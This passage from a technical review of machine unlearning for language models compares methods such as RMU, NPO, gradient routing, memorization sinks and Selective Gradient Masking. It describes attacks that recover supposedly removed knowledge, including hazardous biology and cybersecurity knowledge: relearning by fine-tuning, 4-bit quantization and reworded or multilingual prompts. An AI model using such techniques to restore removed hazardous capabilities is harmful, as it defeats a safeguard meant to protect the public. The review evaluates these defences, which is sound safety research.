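On biology, the probability stayed low even after the stronger attack. The remaining reduction on animal abuse is much smaller. Sondej and colleagues put it at 13% and argue that it compounds, because the score is a probability per token. A 50-token answer would keep about 0.1% of its original probability (0.87⁵⁰). But that figure applies to one exact wording, which the model would hardly ever have produced anyway at such low probabilities per token. The model could still express the same attitude in other words.

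The factor of 4 to 40 also needs careful interpretation because it divides by the baselines' drop, which was often close to zero. On biology, NPO and RMU barely lowered the answer probability before they reached the damage limit, so they had little forgetting to lose. A looser limit might have let them forget more to begin with. The comparison is fair for a developer who can tolerate only that much damage, but the ratio is less useful for measuring how fast each method's forgetting wears off.

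In a further experiment, the researchers tested more directly whether location matters by confining the update to one band of directions at a time and then running the relearning attack. Updates to weaker directions generally caused more forgetting, and the attack reversed less of it. One exception was animal abuse on Qwen, where updates to the stronger bands caused more forgetting at first, but it was less durable. These results support the general idea behind masking, that restricting an update can make its effect last, but the experiment restricted directions rather than individual weights.

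The version in the main experiments computes its directions from forget data alone. Sondej and colleagues now recommend computing them from the retain set and weakening them more strongly. Using retain data again improved the choice of where to change the model. With the stronger weakening in both cases, Qwen's answer probability on the famous people after relearning was 37.5% with directions from the forget set and 23.8% with directions from the retain set.

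### Rounding the weights to fewer bits

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits so that a model needs less memory. People routinely quantize models to run them on cheaper hardware, but this can unintentionally reverse unlearning, because rounding a weight may erase a small change that unlearning made to it.

Suppose the weights are spread evenly between −1 and 1. With 4 bits there are 16 levels, so neighbouring levels are 2/15, or about 0.133, apart. If unlearning shifts every weight by 0.01, only the weights within 0.01 of a rounding boundary in the direction of the shift round to a different level. These are 0.01 / 0.133 = 7.5% of the weights. The other 92.5% round to the same value as before unlearning. With 8 bits there are 256 levels, 2/255 or about 0.0078 apart. The shift is larger than this gap, so every weight changes level.

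| Shift in each weight | Weights that change level, 4 bits | Weights that change level, 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.75% | 12.75% |
| 0.01 | 7.5% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 75% | 100% |

*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found this effect in existing unmasked unlearning methods, which combined gradient ascent or NPO with a term to protect the retained data. In one example, quantizing an unlearned model brought its retention of the target knowledge back to about 89%. The paper attributes this to the original and unlearned weights being so close that most of them round to the same values.

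*Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) argues that unlearning methods keep their weight changes small to avoid damaging other knowledge, and that these changes are then usually smaller than a 4-bit quantization step, so rounding the weights to 4 bits can erase them. An 8-bit step is often fine enough to preserve them. The paper proposes unlearning through low-rank adapters instead of a mask.

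However, the arithmetic doesn't fully explain the recovery. The 7.5% of weights that change level each jump by 0.133, more than 13 times the intended shift, so the average change over all the weights is still 0.01. Rounding turns many small changes into a few large ones, which might preserve an effect that depends on the sum of thousands of weights but destroy one that depends on a precise pattern. The share of weights that change level is therefore a useful warning sign, but the quantized model still has to be tested.

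*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* proposes SURE, a masked method that raises the learning rate so that weight changes are large enough to survive the rounding in quantization. Large updates to the whole model would damage other knowledge, so SURE uses a saliency mask to confine them to the parts most strongly tied to the forget set.

In the rounding example, suppose a mask opens a tenth of the weights and unlearning shifts each of them by 0.1 instead of 0.01. Then 75% of the open weights change level after rounding. That is 7.5% of the whole model, the same share as when unlearning shifts every weight by 0.01. With the mask, however, all the changes that survive rounding are in the chosen weights, where they make up most of the intended update.

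This is a reason to use a mask, but not necessarily a saliency mask. To reach nearly complete forgetting, Lee and colleagues needed a learning rate six times as high for randomly chosen weights as for the selected ones. Larger steps may survive rounding better, so a random mask could work as well as SURE's or better after quantization. Comparing the two masks after quantization, at equal forgetting and equal retention, would show whether saliency helps here.

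### Updating only some layers

FOM-UL, the method introduced in *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026), scores whole layers and updates only the highest-scoring ones, which makes it a coarse gradient mask. To check whether the update survives rounding, the paper defines the bin-change fraction, the share of edited weights that round to a different value after unlearning. At 4 bits, this fraction was 5.6% for FOM-UL, higher than for the methods that updated every layer.

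That figure is modest, since 94.4% of the edited weights still rounded to their old values. If the weights were spread as in the example above, 5.6% would correspond to an average shift of about 0.0075. The fraction also counts only edited weights, so if a method edits a quarter of the model, only 1.4% of all the weights have changed level. A method that edits every weight and has a fraction of 2% would change the level of more weights in total, though perhaps less useful ones.

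*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) uses retained data as well. It updates only the layers whose gradients are strong on the forget loss and relatively weak on the retain loss, and adds noise during training to make the result less sensitive to rounding. According to the paper, earlier methods built to withstand quantization can fail so badly that, after rounding, the model does better on the forget set than on the retain set. The paper attributes this partly to updating every layer in the same way.

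### Changed questions

A model can also reveal forgotten information without any change to its weights. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft tested this in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026). Microsoft Research presented the work in a blog post, *Forgotten, or just hidden?*, on 30 November 2026.

One study used NPO, SimNPO, RMU and AltPO to remove two of TOFU's invented authors from a language model with 3 billion weights. None of the four methods uses masking. AltPO resembles NPO but also rewards plausible alternative answers. A second language model rewrote the 40 forget-set questions in eight styles, such as role-play, multiple choice and text completion, and tried again when an attempt failed. A third model, trained on TOFU, scored how much of the correct answer each reply revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a recovery.

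| Method | Forget quality | Recovered, direct request | Recovered, multiple choice | Recovered, average of eight styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 77.5% | 47.5% | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 80.0% | 50.0% | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 80.0% | 45.0% | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 82.5% | 70.0% | 84.3% |

The model without unlearning scored 87.5%, so by this measure unlearning had very little effect. The wording of the questions can't fully explain the contrast with forget quality, because the "direct" style, which is close to just asking the question, recovered about 80%. With only 40 questions, forget quality can also be high because the test misses a difference.

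The recovery rates may also be too high, because the scoring model sometimes gave wrong answers high scores. A person checked ten replies and disagreed with the automatic verdict on three. In one, the unlearned model gave the wrong occupations for both of an author's parents, but the reply scored 0.739, presumably because it was worded like the correct answer. Seven of the ten replies counted as recoveries, and the person accepted five of those. Gupta and colleagues chose the ten to cover a range of cases, so these results can't be used to estimate the error rate.

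Some answers are easy to guess. The paper's main example of a recovered fact is that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which a model might infer from the name. If guessing explained most of the recoveries, the same questions should produce leaks under every method, but leakage scores were only weakly correlated between methods (−0.02 to 0.29). This is some evidence against guessing, though noisy scores would also weaken the correlation. The experiment doesn't include the most useful comparison, which is to give the same prompts to a model trained only on the other authors.

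Translating the questions into seven languages recovered far less, with 33 successes in 1,116 replies (2.95%). This seems to conflict with reports that forgetting in one language often doesn't carry over to others, but the low rate could partly reflect the scoring. Gupta and colleagues scored these replies by ROUGE-L, which counts matching text, and a correct reply in Arabic would barely match an English reference answer.

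The knowledge recovered from a model after unlearning can depend as much on how it answers as on what it is asked. Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) reports that Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap, in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, examined 23 public models after unlearning. The models' accuracy on WMDP's 1,987 cybersecurity questions had fallen towards chance. But when the researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the possible answers, 14 of the 23 still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions the original model had answered correctly.

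Infobae describes two ways the knowledge stayed hidden. In the models with the best scores on the standard test, certain neurons became 20 to 100 times as active on cybersecurity text and disrupted the calculation of the answer. With gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR, none of which uses a gradient mask, the middle layers seemed to calculate the answer before it was suppressed near the output. In some models, restoring a small group of altered neurons brought back the lost answers, whereas restoring random neurons had almost no effect. This is another reason for caution about concentrated updates, because if a few neurons carry the whole change, resetting them may undo it.

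There is less evidence on restricted updates here. RepSelect resisted one kind of changed prompt, in which Sondej and colleagues placed five related questions and their answers before the test question. Llama's accuracy on biology was then 0.1% after RepSelect, 14.8% after SimNPO and 51.1% after NPO, compared with 51.7% without unlearning. A score that close to zero is probably lower than a model never trained on the subject would get, so it may reflect overshooting as well as durability.

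*Suppression is not Deletion* tested four methods for making code-writing models forget outdated ways of using software libraries. One was closer to a mask, but it scaled the change to each weight by an importance score instead of switching weights on or off. The paper's tests ranged from direct prompts to probes in each layer, and linear probes could still distinguish outdated from current usage after unlearning.

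The choice of layers may also affect resistance to rewording. *TULIP* (2026) selects, for each input, the layer at which to apply the forget loss, which leaves the layers above it unchanged. The paper argues that later layers can still recover the answer if the loss acts too early in the network, and that retention suffers if it acts too late, because the update then also changes layers that the model uses to produce all kinds of answers. This fits the tests of sports facts by Guo and colleagues, who found that the stage of processing mattered when the question format changed.

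### Separating recovery from new learning

Feng and colleagues object that a test can itself add information, so an answer that returns after the test may not have been in the model all along. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) raises another possibility, that the model infers a deleted fact from related facts it was allowed to keep. Someone who knows which city a company is headquartered in, and that its founder never left that city, can work out where the founder lives. The unlearning method may then have removed the fact itself, but the retain set still implies it.

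The most direct control is to give the retrained reference the same further training and test. Suppose this raises an unlearned model's accuracy from 20% to 60% and the reference's from 20% to 35%. The reference never had the knowledge, so about 15 of the 40 points are probably due to new learning, guessing or inference. The other 25 are evidence that some of the knowledge remained. For knowledge acquired in pretraining, such a reference usually doesn't exist, which is why Deeb and Roger tested facts that were absent from the retraining data. This prevents the model from learning the answers directly, but it could still learn the format of the questions.

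Invented facts make it practical to obtain a reference. They also rule out the possibility that the model learned the answers from its pretraining data, as *reversing unlearning with compression techniques*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out in repeating the quantization experiment on TOFU. The drawback, which Deeb and Roger identified, is that facts added by fine-tuning may be easier to remove permanently.

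Two models that give the same outputs can differ in how quickly they relearn a removed ability. *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, another LessWrong post, describes a network that was trained from random weights to imitate another model's outputs. It matched those outputs but was slow to learn the missing ability, because it had never built the internal structure behind it. An unlearned model that relearns the ability much faster than such a network has probably kept some of that structure.

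Tests that alter a model's internals need their own controls. *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, also on LessWrong, removed selected directions from the activations of unlearned models and compared this with removing matched and random directions. Accuracy on the forgotten subject rose for some unlearning methods, while the controls caused no significant recovery. Gradient difference and a variant of NPO, neither of which uses a mask, showed no confirmed recovery. Shone and Dunlap's comparison with random neurons likewise shows that the answers didn't return just because the researchers had disturbed the model.

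Quantization is less open than the other tests to the objection that the test itself taught the model the answer, because simple rounding uses no examples. If a 4-bit copy of the unlearned model gives answers that the unlearned model had stopped giving, and a 4-bit copy of the retrained reference does not, the information must have been in the unlearned weights.

Researchers disagree about how far better methods can solve the problem. *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning* suggests that no method applied after training will remove knowledge both robustly and efficiently. Sondej and colleagues present RepSelect as evidence that a method can do both, at least when the update avoids the directions that an attacker restores. According to Infobae, Shone and Dunlap doubt that a trained model can completely forget cybersecurity knowledge that was missing from the list of data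 to remove. They propose keeping hazardous information separate during training.

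## Can a model be trained so that target knowledge sits in removable weights?

A developer who controls training can set aside some weights before training starts, mask the gradients so that the target knowledge forms there, and delete those weights afterwards. This avoids having to search a finished model for the knowledge. The aim is for the dedicated weights to behave like the first weight in the three-weight example, which a developer could delete without changing the retain output. Researchers have tried this in pretraining on models of up to 1.7 billion weights, although the cleanest results come from switching the dedicated weights off, not from deleting them.

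### Gradient routing

Except in LACUNA's training, the gradient masks described so far treat every example alike. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, give different examples different masks. With mᵢ for the mask of example i, the update for a batch of examples is

new weights = old weights − η · Σ (mᵢ ⊙ gradientᵢ).

In the simplest version, a mask lets examples about the target update only the dedicated weights, while other examples can update all the weights. Every prediction still uses all the weights.

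In practice, Cloud and colleagues apply the mask to neurons. Backpropagation sends an error signal from the output back through the layers, and a zero in the mask stops the signal at that neuron. In code, they replace each activation a with

m · a + (1 − m) · stop(a),

where stop(a) has the same value as a but lets no gradient through. The expression equals a whatever m is, so the model's predictions stay the same.

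They tested this on a language model with 28 million weights, trained from scratch on 400,000 simple children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned a tree, forest or woodland, about a fifth of the data. Their procedure, called Expand, Route, Ablate, works as follows:

1. Expand: add 64 new neurons to the MLP in each of the first five layers.
2. Route: train the whole model on all the stories. On words typical of forget stories, weaken or reverse the updates to the original neurons in those layers, and let the new neurons learn normally.
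3. Ablate: delete the new neurons, then repair the damage by fine-tuning on 64 retain stories, usually for two steps or fewer.

The masks here can take fractional and negative values. The word "tree" never occurs in retain stories, so its gradient reaches the original neurons with a multiplier of −0.75, which pushes them away from predicting it. "Bird" is about four times as common in forget stories as in retain stories and gets a multiplier of roughly 0.27. "Mom" is common in both and gets a multiplier of almost 1.

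To imitate imperfect labelling, Cloud and colleagues left some forget stories unlabelled and treated them as retain stories. Whenever labels were incomplete, routing raised the forget loss more than data filtering, which trains a model without the labelled stories. The forget loss remained higher with routing after they retrained both models on 64 forget stories. However, routing also led to a higher retain loss, which grew with the amount of text they routed. With complete labels, filtering was the most resistant to retraining, and routing did about as well as RMU after they corrected for routing's general loss of ability.

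The deletion also left visible damage. Given an opening about a big oak tree, a filtered model wrote a fluent story about a tree named Bob who went shopping for thread. The routed model produced sentences such as "So one day it got a yummy." Cloud and colleagues had worried that the original neurons were just learning to avoid the routed words. Preliminary measurements suggest they were not, because the routed model had a lower loss than the filtered one on those words. But it had a higher loss on the rest of the forget stories, so broader damage remains possible.

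### Virology in a larger model

Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words and word pieces, including "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers of a model with 0.7 billion weights. They deleted those neurons, fine-tuned the model briefly on general web text, and then retrained it on two biology documents from the WMDP forget set. The table gives the loss at each stage, where higher means worse predictions.

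| Test text | Before deletion | After deletion | After both rounds of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology documents | 2.596 | 4.283 | 2.778 |
| The same, without the 20 routed words | 2.567 | 4.205 | 2.738 |
| General web text | 2.925 | 4.864 | 2.957 |

At the end, loss was 0.182 above its starting value on the biology documents and 0.032 above on general text. The typical probability given to the correct next token therefore fell by about 17% on the biology documents and 3% on general text. The biology loss rose almost as much with the 20 routed words excluded, so the effect reached beyond those words.

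But deletion alone hurt general text more than biology. Biology was hurt more only after the fine-tuning, which used about 4 million tokens of general text and two biology documents. That imbalance may explain some of the difference. When Cloud and colleagues deleted the same extra neurons from a small control model trained without routing, its performance barely dropped. A similar control for the larger model would show how much of the 0.182 comes from routing.

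### Absorption

Cloud and colleagues argue that routing has an advantage over filtering the data with the same labels when some examples of the target are unlabelled. The model tends to use the dedicated weights for those examples too, an effect they call absorption. They propose that routing the labelled examples builds features in the dedicated weights that are useful for the whole subject. Because those weights take part in every prediction, they also reduce the error on unlabelled examples. With less error left to correct, training does less to build the same features in the other weights.

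A model with one general weight and one dedicated weight shows the effect. Its output on the target is the sum of the two weights. Both start at 0, and training should bring the output to 3. Suppose half the target examples are labelled and mixed evenly with the rest. A labelled example updates only the dedicated weight, and an unlabelled one updates both equally. The dedicated weight learns twice as fast, so training stops when it reaches 2 and the general weight reaches 1. Deleting the dedicated weight leaves an output of 1. If the developer had instead filtered out the labelled half, the general weight would have learned the full 3 from the other half. With 90% of the examples labelled, routing would leave an output of about 0.27 after the deletion.

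Absorption depends on the dedicated weights being active on unlabelled text. Cloud and colleagues compared routing with an architecture called DEMix, which gives each kind of data its own module and runs only that module. Deleting DEMix's forget module raised the forget loss only when every forget story had a label. The two-weight model behaves the same way, because a general weight that works alone on unlabelled examples has to reach 3 by itself. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) later reported more direct signs of absorption using Selective Gradient Masking, a variant of routing.

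Absorption can also capture more than the developer wants. In another experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed the single word "California" to one entry in the list of numbers that a language model passes between its layers. After training, the words most closely tied to that entry included "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas". Capturing related words is useful if the target is a subject whose vocabulary nobody can list in full, but a developer who wanted to remove only knowledge of California might also remove some knowledge of Oregon.

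### Memorization sinks

Routing can also make the general weights depend on the ones due for deletion. Suppose the dedicated weight has already reached 3, and a retain example whose output adds both weights should give 2. If the example can update only the general weight, that weight moves to −1. Deleting the dedicated weight then changes the output from 2 to −1.

In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) call this co-adaptation and report observing it in a small language model. They let repeated stories update only one group of neurons and all other stories update only another. The model generalized worse than an ordinary one even before they removed anything. Removing the first group worsened generalization further, and the harm grew as training went on. Their masks were stricter than those of Cloud and colleagues, who let retain text update every weight, so the result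 doesn't carry over directly. But the damage to performance on general text in the virology experiment suggests that routing has a similar problem.

Their alternative targets verbatim memorization, where a model learns to recite passages that occur many times in its training data. In the main small-scale test, 70% of the neurons in each MLP were always active and the other 30% formed a pool of "sinks". Each passage had an identifier that selected a fixed 30% of the pool to be active whenever that passage came up, with the rest of the pool off.

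The method relies on models learning and forgetting general patterns differently from exact wording. Many passages reinforce a general pattern such as grammar, so it builds up in the shared neurons. The exact wording of one passage isn't reinforced this way, and training on other text keeps overwriting it in those neurons. The passage's sinks are off for most other text, so they face less interference and the wording accumulates in them. The shared neurons also have to work with many different sets of sinks, which makes them less likely to depend on any one set.

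After training, Ghosal and colleagues switched off the entire pool. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, this closed at least half of the gap in loss between the repeated stories and unseen ones. Performance on unseen stories stayed close to what ordinary training achieves. The shared neurons had therefore learned from the repeated text, though they had probably kept some of its wording too. This learning is the method's advantage over deleting duplicates in advance. The method still worked well when 10% of the identifiers were wrong, but much less well when half were.

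### Natively unlearnable models

Switching off the whole pool removes memorized text from every passage at once. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) adapts the design so that a developer can remove one source at a time, such as an article, a publisher or a cluster of documents on one subject. A random-number generator seeded with the source's name picks its sinks. When the model processes text from that source, it multiplies the activations of all other sinks by zero, so they don't affect the prediction and the text can't train them. The sets of sinks overlap, which avoids the need for millions of separate sets of neurons.

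Researchers trained a model with 1 billion weights on Wikipedia and treated each of its roughly 6 million articles as a source. Every layer had 500 shared neurons and 8,000 sink neurons, of which 100 were active for any one article. To "unlearn" an article, they had the model answer questions about it with the sink neurons of the most similar other article active instead of its own. This requires no further training and changes no weights.

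The test used fill-in-the-blank questions based on the articles and scored them with the inverse of TOFU's truth ratio, so a score above 1 means the model favours the correct answer over the wrong ones. After the switch, scores fell close to 0 for most facts found in only one article and barely changed for facts found in several. Some single-article facts survived, but a model retrained without the article could also predict them, presumably from related articles. NPO and gradient ascent, applied to the finished model, damaged the shared facts about as fast as the facts they were supposed to remove.

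In a second experiment, the training data included the seven Harry Potter books as one source among 5,000 clusters of web text. With the books' sinks turned off, the model matched a reference model trained without the books on three measures: its loss on the text, its answers to 200 questions, and how hard it was to extract passages with optimized prompts. When fine-tuned on part of the books, it also relearned the rest no faster than the reference model did. The effect of unlearning with NPO disappeared within ten steps of the same fine-tuning.

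Any loss in ordinary performance was too small to detect. The new design averaged 56.0% accuracy on four benchmarks, compared with 55.5% for a standard model with the same number of weights. But both models are weak. On one benchmark with two options per question, they scored 53% and 51%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so that benchmark could hardly have shown a loss. Ghosal and colleagues also found that the new design stored about as many Wikipedia facts as a standard model.

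| | Gradient routing | Memorization sinks | Natively unlearnable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needs a label | Examples of the target | Repeated passages | The source of every document |
| Dedicated neurons active in training | All, on all text | A fixed 30% for each passage | A fixed 1.25% for each article |
| Removal | Delete all dedicated neurons | Switch off all sinks | Use another source's sinks |
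| Ordinary performance | Higher retain loss | About the same | About the same |
| Largest model | 0.7 billion weights | 1.7 billion | 1 billion |

### Switching off and deleting

Switching off an article's sinks leaves the article in the model. Anyone who has the weights and knows the scheme can generate the article's mask from its title and turn the sinks back on. The relearning test did not cover this, because the simulated attacker left the sinks off. Switching may be enough to stop users from reaching the text if a company keeps the model on its own servers. It gives little protection if the company publishes the weights, and it may not satisfy a law that requires erasure.

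Ghosal and colleagues say a developer could make the removal permanent by setting the source's sinks to zero, but they did not test this. Their Wikipedia settings suggest that it would also remove sinks that other articles use. Each article uses 1.25% of the sinks in a layer, so each sink serves about 75,000 articles. Zeroing one article's sinks would remove an average of 1.25% of every other article's sinks. After 55 such deletions, half the pool would be gone. A larger pool would slow this loss, and Ghosal and colleagues found that lower overlap also helps the model retain more facts, but the developer would have to store even more neurons that do nothing on most text.

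### The limits these designs share

Dedicated weights take up capacity. In the Wikipedia model, only 600 of the 8,500 neurons in a layer contribute to any one prediction, and the published code computes all of them before multiplying most by zero. Ghosal and colleagues argue that this burden shrinks with scale, because memorization sinks reduced general performance less in larger models. Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that routing is sensitive to the choice of data, neurons and multipliers, which makes it hard to balance forgetting against retention. They expect better methods to reduce this sensitivity.

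The developer also has to decide before training what they might want to remove. Absorption allows the labels to be incomplete, but someone still has to name the subject. Labelling everything by source avoids having to guess which source will need to be removed, but it doesn't help with requests that cut across sources, which Ghosal and colleagues call an open problem. If a phone number appears in two articles, removing one of them should leave the number in the model, just as retraining without that article would. This is the right result when a newspaper withdraws an article, but not when the number's owner wants it removed.

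It is unclear whether knowledge that the target shares with other subjects should go in the removable weights. Cloud and colleagues give the example of biological weapons, which require much of the same knowledge as ordinary biology. They suggest that routing might allow a better trade-off than filtering out all of biology, but don't claim that it removes the conflict. One of their simplest experiments shows that features learned from one set of data can also encode another. They trained a network to compress images of only the handwritten digits 5 to 9, then trained a separate decoder to redraw all ten digits from part of the compressed code. The decoder redrew 0 to 4 as accurately as 5 to 9, although the compressing network had never trained on 0 to 4.

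Ghosal and colleagues put shared knowledge in the shared neurons and accept that it survives. They judge unlearning against the retrained reference, and by that standard a fact the model can infer from other sources should stay. It may be too weak a standard for hazardous knowledge, because a model that never read the dangerous documents might still work out some of what they contain.

None of these methods can isolate knowledge that an existing model has already spread across its weights. LACUNA's masked training started from existing models, but it could confine only details that were new to them. It is also unclear whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot, which Ghosal and colleagues leave to future work. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial answer.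 It adds new neurons to a finished model and routes unwanted behaviour into some of them during later training, but deleting those neurons removes only what the model learned after they were added.

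## How completely does Selective Gradient Masking remove a subject learned in pretraining?

Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM) is a variant of gradient routing that Shilov and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Data Filtering* in December 2025. In their largest experiment, it removed biology knowledge from a small language model about as thoroughly as leaving the biology articles out of training, and the knowledge returned about as slowly. But they measured only how well the model predicts text, and their models had at most 254 million weights. No independent replication of the removal result is known.

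### What each kind of text can change

SGTM reserves the same small part of every layer before training starts. In the 254-million-weight model, it reserves one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each of the 16 layers. Including the connections into and out of them, these make up about 4.2 million weights, or 1.7% of the model.

The training program then treats three kinds of text differently.

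| Text | Weights used for the prediction | Weights that training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target | All | Dedicated only |
| Labelled as something else | General only | General only |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

On labelled target text, Selective Gradient Masking computes the full gradient, then sets it to zero for the general weights. On text labelled as non-target, it sets the outputs of the dedicated heads and neurons to zero while the model makes its prediction. Those heads and neurons then don't affect the loss, so their gradient is also zero, and the general weights learn to predict without them. Unlabelled text trains the whole model as usual. In the main experiments, 90% of the text labelled as non-target was treated as unlabelled, along with any target text that the labelling had missed.

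After training, the developer sets the dedicated weights to zero. This can leave some tokens with probabilities worse than chance, which would raise the loss and make the forgetting look deeper than it is. Shilov and colleagues therefore raise or lower each token's score everywhere, fitting one correction for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. They apply the same correction to the models they compare SGTM with.

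### Where SGTM departs from earlier gradient routing

Cloud and colleagues stopped the error signal at chosen neurons, whereas SGTM lets the signal through and blocks the changes to the weights. An example with a single neuron shows how the two methods differ.

Suppose a general neuron multiplies an input of 1 by an incoming weight of 2, then multiplies the result by an outgoing weight of 3, giving an output of 6. If the right answer is 5 and the loss is half the squared error, the error is 1 and the gradients are as follows.

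| Method | Incoming weight | Outgoing weight | Signal passed to earlier layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Earlier gradient routing | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| SGTM | 0 | 0 | 6 |

SGTM avoids two problems with the earlier method. Under that method, target text can still change the outgoing weight of a general neuron, so that weight can store some of the target knowledge. The dedicated weights in earlier layers also lose part of their learning signal.

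The earlier method also masked only some layers, such as the first eight in the virology experiment, so every kind of text could update the rest. SGTM masks all layers. It also switches the dedicated weights off for some of the text, which should reduce co-adaptation, the general weights' reliance on the weights that will be deleted.

### Removing Spanish from a bilingual model

The first experiment tested how well SGTM works when some labels are wrong. Shilov and colleagues took TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and translated all of it into Spanish with the language model Claude 3 Haiku. This gave them 466 million tokens of English and 718 million of Spanish. They trained models of 8, 18, 34 and 64 million weights on both languages, with Spanish as the target for removal.

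The researchers left a chosen share of the Spanish stories unlabelled to imitate a classifier that misses part of the target. They mainly compared Selective Gradient Masking with data filtering based on the same labels.

When filtering missed even a few Spanish stories, the model's Spanish clearly improved. As the missed share grew, the loss on Spanish fell more slowly with SGTM and the earlier form of gradient routing than with filtering. When 1% of the Spanish was missed (about 7 million tokens), the SGTM model ended with nearly the same Spanish loss as a model trained on no Spanish. Its English was somewhat worse than the filtered model's, about as good as that model's had been 80% of the way through training. But at any given level of English, the SGTM model was worse at Spanish than the filtered model.

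Shilov and colleagues also varied the opposite error, English stories wrongly labelled as Spanish. SGTM removed more knowledge of Spanish than filtering did at most combinations of the two errors, and its lead was largest when the classifier caught between 40% and 80% of the Spanish. Filtering could match it only when the classifier caught everything. SGTM harmed English performance most when the labels were nearly perfect. So a developer with excellent labels has little reason to prefer SGTM, but the case for it strengthens as the labels get worse.

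### How much leaks into the other weights

Shilov and colleagues also measured how much the general weights learned from the Spanish that nobody had labelled. They trained a series of ordinary models on all the English plus increasing amounts of Spanish, and recorded the Spanish loss of each. For a given SGTM model, they could then look up how much Spanish an ordinary model needs to do equally well, and define

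leakage = equivalent Spanish tokens / unlabelled Spanish tokens.

With a fifth of the Spanish unlabelled, the SGTM model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion, it did as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so its leakage was 0.965 / 144, or about 0.007. Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because an ordinary model learns from every story the filter misses.

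In the 64-million-weight model, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish data unlabelled. Smaller models leaked more. This trend is encouraging, particularly because the dedicated part stayed at one head and 64 neurons per layer, so it made up a smaller share of the larger models. But the models span only an eightfold range of sizes, and all are tiny by current standards.

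These figures may understate how much Spanish the model kept. Shilov and colleagues left out the correction of token scores here to limit the number of settings. If deletion gave some Spanish words absurdly low probabilities, the loss would be too high and the equivalent number of tokens too small. Ordinary models, with nothing deleted, would not have this problem. Leakage also counts tokens rather than knowledge, and the first million tokens of a language probably teach far more than the hundredth million, so a model with a leakage of 0.007 probably kept more than 0.7% of its Spanish.

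The labelling errors were also random, so the labelled stories resembled the missed ones. A real classifier is more likely to miss particular kinds of text, such as hazardous chemistry in an article about a factory accident. The dedicated weights might never learn to respond to such text.

To find out why so little leaks, Shilov and colleagues fed test stories to a model trained with perfect labels and measured the unmasked gradient, dividing its length by the length of the weights it would change. Spanish stories produced gradients mainly in the dedicated weights, as absorption predicts. But the gradient in the general weights was almost as large for Spanish as for English, which fits poorly with leakage below 2%. They acknowledge the mismatch and suggest that the gradient's direction matters as well as its size.

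### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

English and Spanish share few words, so they should be easy to separate. Biology is harder to separate because it overlaps with medicine, chemistry and many other subjects. For the biology experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. They labeled each article with the topic that Wikipedia's topic classifier scored highest. Biology accounted for 3.7% of the tokens.

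They added no label errors, because labels for whole articles are already imprecise. For example, an article filed under medicine may explain how a virus enters a cell. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. Both filtered models trained for the same number of steps as the others, so they trained more on the remaining subjects.

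Because differences in loss are hard to interpret, Shilov and colleagues converted each loss into a compute penalty. They trained ordinary models of four sizes and fitted the curve

loss = α · C^(−β)

to their results, where C is the amount of computation and α and β are constants. If a model's loss on some text is what the curve gives for 60% of the full computation, its penalty on that text is 40%. A negative penalty means that the model did better than the ordinary one.

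| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

SGTM lost the most biology knowledge. Its loss on related subjects fell between those of the two filters, because it could still learn from the medicine and chemistry articles that the strict filter had removed. The weak filter lost 7% on these subjects, which suggests that removing biology articles alone slightly reduces knowledge of medicine and chemistry. The other 31 points of SGTM's loss come from the method itself. Absorption may explain them, if the dedicated weights captured medicine along with biology, as routing "California" captured Oregon.

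SGTM also had the worst general knowledge of the three, 15 to 20 points behind the filters. Part of this gap comes from the extra general text in the filtered runs. To account for this, Shilov and colleagues compared the models at equal general loss, using earlier checkpoints of the filtered models. SGTM still had the higher biology loss. They found the same pattern when they targeted military history and warfare instead.

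The 99% figure is an extrapolation, because it corresponds to 1% of the full computation and the smallest model behind the curve used about 1.8%. It also means that SGTM did worse on biology than a model that had trained on neither biology nor any related subject. Shilov and colleagues read this as a sign that SGTM also removes the biology scattered through other articles. The deletion may instead have overshot, damaging something besides biology knowledge that the model needs for reading biology text. The relearning test below gives this reading some support.

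They also tested other ways of masking on the same data. The earlier form of gradient routing reached a trade-off similar to the weak filter's but learned much more slowly. Its losses at the end of training were about the same as the weak filter's 20% of the way through. Two looser versions of SGTM, which also let biology text update some of the general weights, kept more general knowledge but had a worse trade-off than full masking or either filter. Blocking every path into the general weights therefore seems to matter.

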